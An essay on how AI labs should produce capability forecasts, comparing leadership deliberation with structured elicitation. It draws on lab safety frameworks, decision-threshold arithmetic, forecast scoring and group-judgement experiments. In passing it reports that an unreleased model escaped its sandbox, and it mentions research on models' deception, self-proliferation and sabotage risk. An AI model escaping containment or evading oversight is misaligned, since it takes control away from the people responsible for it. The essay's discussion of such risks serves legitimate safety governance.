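# Should AI labs set internal capability forecasts by leadership deliberation or structured elicitation?

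## Which lab decisions rest on a capability forecast

A capability forecast is a dated, probabilistic statement about what a future AI model will be able to do, such as "There is a 20% chance that by the end of June 2027 our best model will break into a well-defended computer network without human help." AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, need these forecasts because they commit money, computing power and staff long before a model exists. There are two main ways to make one. Senior people can discuss the evidence until they agree, or the lab can put fixed questions to several people separately and combine their answers by a rule. The better method depends partly on what the forecast is for.

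A test, unlike a forecast, measures how many set tasks an existing model completes with the tools available at the time. A claim about the next model, or about the same model in other hands a year later, is a forecast, though it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single test result as a lower bound on ability, because people keep finding better ways to get work out of a model after the test is over. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), evaluators set alert thresholds meant to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment, which is a forecast based partly on test scores.

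Some forecasts come largely from a formula. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of models, describes one by Snell and colleagues (2024). Training a small model further on one target task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. From the point where it appears, the researchers fit a law that predicts whether the ability will emerge in models with up to four times as much training compute (computing power). This forecast is more useful for planning the next training run than for planning two generations ahead.

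*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) deals with a slower kind of test: experiments that measure "harmful uplift", or how much more damage people could do with a model than without it. These can take months, while new models arrive week by week. The proposed remedy is a regression on data from older models,

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

where U is the uplift, each BM is a score on a public benchmark, and each β is the amount by which uplift moves with that score. A lab could then run the new model on the benchmarks in an afternoon and read off an estimate. Somebody would still have to judge whether a relation that held for old models holds for one with a new training method. Formulas of this sort can feed a leaders' discussion or a survey of experts, and they replace neither.

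### The decisions

Labs use forecasts to decide whether to start, continue or pause developing a model, and whether to release it. Many of these decisions depend on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the lab's own policy calls for stronger safeguards or a new decision.

The earliest decision that rests on a capability forecast is whether to start a training run. The lab can test only smaller predecessors at that point, so the decision depends almost entirely on the forecast. In August 2026, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it first trained and tested on a smaller scale, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

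The next decision is whether to scale up a run. Here the lab can examine partly trained copies of the model, so the forecast covers only what further training will add. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer, based partly on a forecast and partly on an accident that had already happened. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, traced the slowdown to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI cited a security incident involving the company Hugging Face and early evidence about a coming model, Astra.

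Labs use models internally before release, often giving them access to sensitive systems, so they must decide separately whether to allow internal use. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes one such decision. After a few days of tests, the company concluded that it could not "rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It gave no probability that Astra had reached the threshold, and "cannot rule out" could mean 2% or 40%.

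Deciding whether to release a model requires less forecasting, because the lab can test the finished model, but it still has to forecast what outsiders will later manage to do with it. A lab that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, cannot take them back, so its forecast has to cover years. A forecast of a few months may be enough for a model that the lab runs on its own computers and can withdraw.

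Labs most need a forecast for safeguards that take months or years to build. Suppose a security system takes nine months to build and a model will cross the threshold in six. A lab that starts today will have the system three months late, while one that waits for a test to confirm the crossing will have it nine months late. Anthropic weighed one such project, isolating its networks, against a forecast. After early discussions, the company doubted that the project was feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks companies that sign it to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and it accepts time ranges or probability distributions.

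### Who forecasts and who decides

In leadership deliberation, senior people discuss evidence such as test results and reports from research teams, then settle on a shared view. They don't have to write down their own estimates first, and nobody scores the forecast afterwards. The forecast may be a probability or a statement such as "we think this is unlikely before next summer".

Structured elicitation means collecting estimates from people by a fixed procedure. Everyone answers the same questions independently, and a rule announced in advance, such as taking the mean or median, combines the answers into one forecast. Versions of the procedure range from anonymous surveys in several rounds to prediction markets, in which people trade contracts on the outcome. (AI researchers also use "elicitation" in a different sense, to mean getting a model to show its full ability in a test.)

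Neither leadership deliberation nor structured elicitation determines who makes the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, internal experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision. A chief executive can take a forecast from a survey of two hundred engineers and still decide alone. Forecasting and deciding also require different knowledge. A forecaster estimates how likely an ability is by a certain date, while whoever decides must also judge how damaging a delay would be and how bad the harm would be. People who agree on the forecast can differ widely on those judgments. When one group does both jobs in one conversation, an outsider cannot easily tell whether "we are comfortable going ahead" means that the leaders think the danger is improbable or that they think a delay would be too damaging.

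### The action threshold

A simple rule connects the forecast to the decision. Let p be the probability that a model will have some dangerous ability. Let C be the cost of a precaution, and L the loss that the precaution would prevent if the ability does arrive. A lab that takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. A lab that does not take it pays nothing if the ability fails to appear and loses L if it does appear, so its expected loss is p × L. The precaution is worth its cost when

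p × L > C, or p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. An ability does not always lead to harm, so L must account for the probability that it does. If the ability would lead to a loss of 200 units in one case out of ten, and the precaution would prevent all of it, L is 20.

Take an invented precaution with C = 3 and L = 20. The action threshold is 3/20, or 15%.

| Forecast | Expected loss without the precaution | Cost of the precaution | Better choice |
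|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 3 | Go without |
| 25% | 5 | 3 | Take it |
| 30% | 6 | 3 | Take it |
| 60% | 12 | 3 | Take it |

Forecast accuracy matters most near the probability at which a lab would act, because a modest error there can change the decision. If that threshold lies between 5% and 25%, the lab's decision depends on whether it believes an adviser who says 5% or one who says 25%, but it would act the same way on estimates of 30% and 60%, even though those are further apart.

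A forecast error does the most harm when the true probability is far from the threshold and the forecast falls on the other side of it. If the true probability is 16% and the forecast is 14%, the lab skips a precaution it should have taken, but its expected loss rises only from 3 to 3.2. If the true probability is 60%, the same forecast raises the expected loss from 3 to 12.

Even the rule for combining answers can determine whether a lab takes a precaution. Suppose the lab takes it when the combined forecast is above 15%, and five people answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The lab would take the precaution if it used the mean, which is 21%, but not if it used the median, which is 10%. If it chooses the rule after seeing the answers, it is in effect choosing whether to take the precaution.

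Labs choose among several precautions, each with its own threshold. If a complete halt costs 10 and prevents the same loss of 20, its threshold is 50%, so the adviser who said 30% would reject the halt and the one who said 60% would support it. As an example of a precaution's cost, OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that it monitors when models run. The loss, L, is harder to estimate, and it depends partly on a moral choice about whose losses to count. If 5 of the 20 units would fall on the lab and 15 on everyone else, a lab that counts only its own losses has a threshold of 3/5, or 60%, for a precaution that costs 3. If the loss is 300 units, the threshold for that precaution falls to 1%. Decisions about severe harms can therefore depend on whether the chance is 0.5% or 2%, and intuition is little help in judging probabilities that small.

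### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

Nobody can check a forecast unless it answers a resolvable question, one with a date, precise terms and an agreed way of settling the answer. For example, a lab could make "Will our next model be dangerous at hacking?" resolvable by asking instead, "By 30 June 2027, will a model of ours complete at least eight of these ten intrusion tasks without human help, according to the evaluation team's report?"

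Such questions are hard to write. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and the company counts it as crossed if, among other things, it comes to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress. Staff then asked whether it would count if overall progress were steady or slowing, but much faster than it would have been without AI tools. Two forecasters who agreed on every fact could have given different answers until July 2026, when Anthropic ruled that this would not count and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

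A forecast used for a go/no-go decision may also be impossible to check, because if it persuades the lab to cancel the run, nobody finds out what the model could have done. The lab can make the question conditional on the run going ahead and void it otherwise, but then the most alarming forecasts are the least likely to be scored.

Once enough questions have resolved, a lab can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gives each of ten events a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated if three happen, but has given the lab no information about which three to prepare for.

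The Brier score is the usual remedy. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. If one forecaster gives an event 10%, another gives it 60%, and it happens, the first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it had not happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.36. A score on one event is therefore weak evidence of skill, so forecasters are compared on their average over many events. The forecaster who said 30% ten times averages 0.21. Another who gave 90% to the three events that happened and 10% to the seven that did not averages 0.01, despite being somewhat too cautious.

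The score also gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, as long as they care only about the score. Someone who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The choice of p doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

A lab that acts on a forecast may incur a greater total loss than it would have if it had known the outcome. With L fixed at 1, the average of this extra loss over all action thresholds from 0 to 100%, weighted equally, is exactly half the Brier score. The score is therefore a fair summary for a lab whose precautions have thresholds across that whole range. A lab whose hard choices all have thresholds below 15% should also add up the losses that each method's past forecasts would have led to at its actual thresholds, because the method with the better Brier score may lead to greater losses there.

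## How labs forecast and decide now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish policies on who may approve a dangerous model. Specialists write up the evidence and a few senior people decide. The policies describe approval in detail but are much vaguer about forecasting, and Anthropic has dropped its written instruction for evaluators to forecast future test results.

### Who signs off

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), internal experts assess the dangers of the company's models and draft a Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months. Colleagues comment on weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the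 assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose part of its board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose so much. The two officers' approval is therefore enough if the experts find that the absolute risk is low, but the company also needs approval from the board and the trustees if the experts find that the risk is high across the industry and it wants to proceed because its own share is small. The previous policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), also let the two officers make the final decision,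 but they had to share a decision to deploy with both bodies before acting on it.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full Risk Report, and most other staff get a version with few cuts. An employee who thinks the experts are too relaxed can object, but the procedure does not require anyone to ask the recipients for a probability. Anthropic has described Risk Reports as quantifying risk, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) uses words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" for its main claims about misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend). It also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment.

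OpenAI gives the final decision to its chief executive or to someone the chief executive names. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reads a report on a model's capabilities and judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold. The group also reads a report on the safeguards, then recommends a course of action, which leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

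Google leaves these choices to internal councils. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework gave DeepMind's AGI Safety Council as an example. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. When a model reached an alert threshold, a council had to approve the response plan. If the model had reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, Google could put it on general release only after a council accepted the safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk was acceptable.

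All of this is leadership deliberation, with specialists supplying the evidence. Some drafting teams may carefully survey their own members before writing, but the policies do not require it.

### Thresholds that depend on a forecast

Anthropic's capability threshold for automated AI research includes a forecast. The threshold is met if the company expects the pace of AI progress to double, or if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times a competitive cost.

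"Double" means as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the normal rate. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms together multiply "effective compute" by 9 in a normal year, they would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in a doubled year. Effective compute is the computing power that would have had the same effect under the old algorithms. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest stretch of at least three model generations that it has seen without such help. A doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and a continuation of the trend seems likely to bring even faster progress, so Anthropic has to make a forecast even when the doubling has already happened.

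In November 2026 Anthropic used a forecast to declare that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's share-sale documents. In the first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. Anthropic based its 10 November announcement on its general pace of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what existing models had shown. The system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated 9 November. In it Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold.

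Acting on an expectation makes sense here because benchmarks reflect faster research only after that research has produced a better model, and a company that waits for them will be late. But the forecast was too vague to score, because Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or by when.

Measurement did not settle the matter either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to an unredacted version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated 1.97 from the private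 figures. In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold increase over the year, and a factor of 2 gives an 81-fold increase. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. That rough head count was the closest the episode came to structured elicitation, and it came with no published probabilities.

Anthropic forecasts how future models will score. METR saw some of these forecasts but could not discuss them, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the forecasts came from a fitted curve, a survey or a meeting.

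Crossing the threshold did not commit Anthropic to a pause. For this level, the company plans ambitious security projects and near-complete logging of its own AI development. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model over the threshold. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone. After the November announcement, it said it was still working out the implications.

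The promise to delay depends on a forecast about rivals. Anthropic will hold back development and deployment as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a model over the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then need a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Suppose insiders think there is a 20% chance that a rival is six months behind. The policy has no number that would tell them whether this counts as clear evidence of a lead, and if it does not, this particular promise does not apply. (Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances too.)

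Anthropic's original commitment did not depend on what rivals did. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the company promised in 2023 to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. That argument may be right, but the change means Anthropic's leaders now have to judge other companies' next models, which they know less about than their own.

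### Forecasts that the rules require

Anthropic's early policy used a numerical safety margin instead of a forecast. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. In October 2024, the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin (reproduced in Anthropic's history of the policy, 2026). Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company removed the fixed margin but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future.

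Informal forecasts took its place. Under Version 2.2, a full assessment had to include an estimate of how likely further training and better ways of drawing out the model's abilities were to improve its test results before the next full round of testing. That round was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. A footnote divided the task into estimating how far widely available techniques would improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks next time. The company hoped eventually to make these forecasts good enough to rely on when judging risk.

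The estimate of performance on the same tasks was close to a resolvable question, because the tasks were fixed, the date was roughly set, and the next round of testing would supply the answer. If Anthropic had attached a probability to each possible result, it could have built up a scored record within a year or two. The clause did not require probabilities, and Anthropic has since removed it. Version 3.4 mentions informal estimates only in the changelog entry for 2024. Risk Reports must include a "Looking forward" section, but it covers plans to monitor and reduce risks and need not contain a prediction.

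The abandoned clause hardly required a structured method, since one evaluator could have satisfied it with a sentence. Structured forecasting may have had more influence on which dangerous capabilities Anthropic chose to prioritise. Version 2.2 lists "input from expert forecasters" among the sources for that choice, along with commissioned research and internal discussion.

OpenAI once made forecasts a trigger for safeguards. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company promised stronger security if its models reached, or were "forecasted to reach", a high level of risk. The wording let the company act early, but did not specify who would make the forecast or how likely a model had to be to reach that level.

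Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (the further training that follows a model's main run). The tests were meant to leave a safety buffer before a model became dangerous. Choosing how often to test amounts to a forecast, because a sixfold gap is safe only if models cannot go from harmless to dangerous within it. The alert thresholds in Google's 2026 framework serve the same purpose and depend on a similar assumption.

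Measure 1.1 of the Safety and Security chapter in the European Code of Practice covers timeline estimates. Companies that sign the chapter define "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of large-scale risk based at least partly on what a model can do. They then estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model above the highest tier their models have reached so far. They must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. They may draw on aggregate forecasts and surveys, including estimates they produce with other companies.

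This requirement comes closer than the labs' own policies to a dated, probabilistic statement, though a company can satisfy it with a time range and no probability. A company could comply by having its leaders choose the range in an afternoon, or by surveying its engineers and publishing the median. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, but have to publish summaries only where necessary, so the AI Office is better placed than the public to compare old estimates with what happened.

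### Exercises from 2020 to 2024

Labs have tried more structured methods, though seldom for the decisions that their policies now cover. Hao (2020), reporting from inside OpenAI for MIT Technology Review, described a yearly vote in which employees estimated when AGI would arrive. Half thought it likely within 15 years, but the estimates varied widely. Employees treated the vote mainly as a fun way to bond, and no decision depended on the result. People also disagree about what counts as AGI.

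Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI feared that the release would speed up the race among AI developers, according to the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). It recruited outside expert forecasters to predict how different release dates, publicity and commercial plans would affect that race. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would each reduce the acceleration. OpenAI released the model in March 2023 without waiting the further six months.

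These forecasts were about how people and companies would react to a model, so they are little evidence of who is best at predicting what a model can do. But they show that a lab can get structured forecasts for a real release decision and still make the decision itself.

For GPT-4's abilities, OpenAI relied on extrapolation from smaller training runs. Its researchers trained a series of small models by the same method and measured each one's loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). They then fitted the curve

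L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is the training compute and a, b and c are constants. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the lab used. The researchers extended the curve to GPT-4's compute and made their prediction shortly after the big run started, without looking at any of its partial results. The final loss came out very close to the prediction, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

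Loss does not tell a lab whether a model can break into a bank. The team therefore also tried to predict an ability, solving problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. On a subset of the problems they assumed that

−mean of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. To see how this works, take a single problem and an invented k of 0.1. A thousandfold increase in compute halves the right-hand side, because 1,000^0.1 is about 2. Halving the logarithm means taking the square root of the pass rate, so a model that solved the problem in 25% of attempts would now solve it in 50%. OpenAI made such predictions from models with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded them before training finished.

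Most of the forecasts were accurate, though OpenAI acknowledged their limits. The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On another task, which tested whether a model could judge a past bet by its odds instead of its outcome, performance had fallen as models got larger. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from earlier models would have predicted the wrong direction. Dangerous abilities that small models lack entirely are even harder to forecast, because when every pass rate is zero there is no trend to fit.

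A year later, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation (acquiring resources and copying themselves) and reasoning about themselves. For the resulting paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), they also commissioned outside forecasts of when future models would reach given levels on such tests. These forecasts were more relevant to a go/no-go decision than a vote on AGI, because the tests gave forecasters something definite to predict. A lab would still have to judge whether a high score meant that a model was dangerous.

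Several practices together come closest to a successor. The fitted laws for emerging abilities and harmful uplift extend the earlier method of predicting from smaller or older models. Anthropic has surveyed some of its own staff about what its models can do, and OpenAI has published dated research goals, but neither is an independent forecast. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its AI research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it responded with longer reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. These reports give leaders more evidence to discuss but do not show how much the experts behind them disagree.

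### A wait before the next model

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would add another decision to the list. A company that trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research to build better models. The wait is meant to stop AI from improving AI faster than people can follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists such "speed limits" as one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing of the frontier.

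Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*.

A fixed wait is attractive where forecasts are poor, because the company has to hold the model back even if its leaders are confident that it is harmless. The leaders must still decide whether a new model is enough of an advance to trigger the wait, which tests can largely answer. When the wait ends, they must decide whether to use the model in research at all, and for that they need a forecast of what it would help to build.

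The length of the wait also depends on a forecast. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one held back. Amodei had earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The proposed law would add about four months, if the forecasting model is accurate.

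Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude lay ahead once self-improvement took off. If each wait delays progress by its full length, six 14-day waits add 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days add 360 to 540 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. To choose the new length, its leaders would need to estimate how much the next model would speed up their research.

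## The case for leadership deliberation

Supporters of leadership deliberation can make five claims for it. First, leaders know things that few others are allowed to know. Second, they decide what the lab will build, so their forecast is partly a plan. Third, people who talk exchange reasons as well as numbers. Fourth, many questions about future models are too vague or too urgent for a survey. Fifth, whoever is accountable for a decision should take responsibility for the judgement behind it. Experiments on group judgement mostly address the third claim. They show that groups fairly reliably do better than individuals, but it is much less clear whether talking works better than simply combining people's answers.

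### What leaders know and decide

Some of the best evidence about an unfinished model is secret. An engineer may see one team's results, while senior people can consider them alongside partly trained models, chip contracts and security incidents from across the company. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI companies "have the greatest expertise on how to use those models", though he was explaining why the companies are themselves a danger (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. A leader can notice such a change in the company's own research before anyone tests the resulting model on a public benchmark.

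This shows that insiders know more than outsiders, but not that executives know more than their engineers. In his interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei said that Anthropic's growth to 2,500 people had made it harder for him to get directly involved in training models. He also speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks and takes questions. If he is as candid there as he says, his staff know much of what he knows. The argument therefore depends on the narrower premise that leaders have evidence that would change the forecast and that they cannot share even with a few trusted employees. Such evidence might include legal advice or a secret chip deal, but usually not test results, since the evaluation team produced them.

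Leaders also control some of the causes of what they forecast. Amodei argues that builders can change the size of the risk, so he rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Builders can also change the timing. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed its next training run, mostly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. An engineer who had assumed the original start date would have forecast too early a date, however well they understood the model.

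Suppose a model has a 60% chance of reaching some ability by the end of June if training starts in November, and a 30% chance if it starts in January. An engineer who thinks the two dates equally likely should forecast 45%, while leaders who have settled on January should forecast 30%. But the leaders could tell the engineer the date, or ask for one forecast for each date, so their control over the plan justifies a private discussion only when the plan must stay secret.

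Their control is also incomplete. Amodei told Patel that a company has to commit to data centres a year or two ahead, and that customer demand then largely determines how much computing power is left for research. If demand is higher than expected, research gets less. If it is lower, research has plenty, but the company may lose money. In his example, a company that buys $1 trillion of computing power a year and takes in only $800 billion goes bankrupt. Leaders' forecasts of their next model therefore depend partly on how well they predict customer demand.

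### Exchanging reasons

Averaging a group's forecasts can fail to combine the evidence its members hold separately. Suppose everyone at a lab initially thinks an ability is 20% likely to emerge, or odds of 1 to 4. An engineer then finds evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if the ability is coming as if it is not, which raises the engineer's odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. An evaluator finds a separate piece of evidence of the same strength and also arrives at 50%, so the average of their forecasts is 50%. If they talk, they can count both pieces of evidence, which makes the odds 16 to 4, or 80%.

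If the engineer and the evaluator had both seen the same test result, 50% would have been right. The lab cannot tell which situation it is in from the two numbers alone, so somebody has to ask for the reasons behind them. But they could exchange those reasons in writing, so the argument supports a meeting only if people explain and question reasons better face to face.

Alan Blinder became interested in committees while he was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000; journal version 2005) reports two experiments that tested whether groups decide more slowly or better than individuals. In each experiment, 20 groups of five students, mostly from Princeton, played a game both alone and together.

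In one game, a computer drew balls from a virtual urn that began half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70:30, and players had to say which colour was now more common. They earned 60 points for a correct answer and lost one point for each draw they waited after the change. Groups averaged 86.8 out of 100 and individuals 83.7. Groups named the right colour 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for individuals, and needed no more draws than individuals did.

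In the other game, players set interest rates for a simulated economy over 20 quarters, trying to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. A hidden shock pushed the economy off course, and random noise made the shock hard to spot. Groups scored 88.3 and individuals 85.3. Groups' first rate change was in the wrong direction in 9.5% of games, compared with 15.7% for individuals. The average, median and best scores among a group's members were all weak predictors of the group's score. *Are two heads better than one?*, the journal version, concludes that "group interactions seem to matter".

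These games resemble a lab's task of deciding from noisy results whether a model has already crossed a capability threshold. They are less like forecasting next year's capabilities, because the players learned their score within minutes and could practise. Blinder and Morgan also compared groups with people playing alone, not with a computer combining five separate votes, so theirs is the wrong comparison for choosing between deliberation and structured elicitation.

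Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), researchers at the Bank of England, did test that in *Committees Versus Individuals*. They had 170 London School of Economics students play a similar interest-rate game in 34 committees of five. Each committee played four rounds with discussion and four without, in an order that varied between committees. In all eight rounds, members voted at their own computers, the computer applied the median vote, and everyone saw the votes without names. Committees again beat individuals, but talking did not improve their performance. The gains came partly from the median, which cancelled out bad votes, and partly from members learning from one another's choices.

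Among these experiments, this result is the strongest evidence against deliberation, but it is not conclusive because the players all saw the same figures and had no private evidence to exchange. The engineer and the evaluator in the example above would have had such evidence.

*Leadership in Groups*, by Blinder and Morgan, reports that in a later version of the game, groups without a designated leader did as well as or better than groups with one, and groups of eight did barely better than groups of four. Those leaders played the same simple game as everyone else, though, and a chief executive who knows something the others do not may contribute more to a discussion.

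### When the right answer is obvious once someone says it

Group discussion works best when a person who finds the right answer can prove it to the others. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues studied this with puzzles in which solvers work out which of ten letters stands for each digit. Solvers propose a sum in letters and receive the answer in letters. If they propose A + A and the answer is A, then A must be zero. Once one person notices this, the others can quickly check it.

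Groups of three, four or five solved these puzzles in fewer steps than the best of an equal number of people working alone. That is a high standard, because nobody knows in advance who the best individual will be. The British Psychological Society, summarizing the 2006 study, reports that groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, and suggests that three is the best size for logic problems.

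Deliberation works this way only if the group shares the concepts needed to solve the problem and has enough information. The person with the answer must be able and willing to explain it, and the others must be able to recognise that it is right. Groups forecasting capabilities usually lack enough information. Nobody in the meeting can prove that a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a well-defended network by June 2027. If one person says 5% and another says 40%, the others have to judge who sounds more convincing, and rank or a wish to agree can then decide the answer.

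Parts of the forecast can still be demonstrable. Someone may point out that the test questions were in the training data, or that a colleague misread the amount of computing power on a chart. A meeting is a good way to catch such mistakes if the people who can spot them are there. Those people are more likely to be evaluators than executives, so Laughlin's results favour including specialists in the discussion rather than limiting it to senior people.

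### One discussion or several

The best-known recent evidence for discussion comes from a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, described in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017). The researchers asked an audience of 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds for each. People then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again in private.

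The researchers had complete answers from 280 groups, or 1,400 people. Averaging the agreed answers of just four groups gave 49% less error than averaging all 1,400 first answers. Individuals' errors fell by 31% after the discussion. Little of this improvement came from having a second try, because averages improved by less than 3% on questions nobody had discussed. The agreed answers also beat seven mechanical rules for combining members' first answers, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. In a smaller repeat of the experiment, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

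But one group's agreed answer was no better than the average of its five members' first answers. The advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged the answers of several groups. Discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but moved the groups' answers further apart, so the groups' errors partly cancelled out when averaged. A lab with one executive team has only one group. To get the benefit found in Buenos Aires, it would need several teams that met separately and a rule for combining their answers, and that procedure would be a form of structured elicitation that includes discussion.

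The task also differed from a capability forecast because the audience estimated facts that somebody already knew, had no careers at stake, and did not have to give probabilities.

The way good groups reason may carry over to leadership deliberation. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes follow-up work in which Navajas's team had people discuss similar questions in chatrooms. Groups did better when they broke a question into parts and agreed on an estimate for each, instead of comparing overall guesses. In one experiment with 240 people in groups of four, the researchers told half the groups to work this way, and those groups made smaller errors. The effect was small to medium, and Stafford cautions that 30 groups on each side is too few for a well-powered test. People who used the method alone did not gain as much, even after the researchers averaged their answers.

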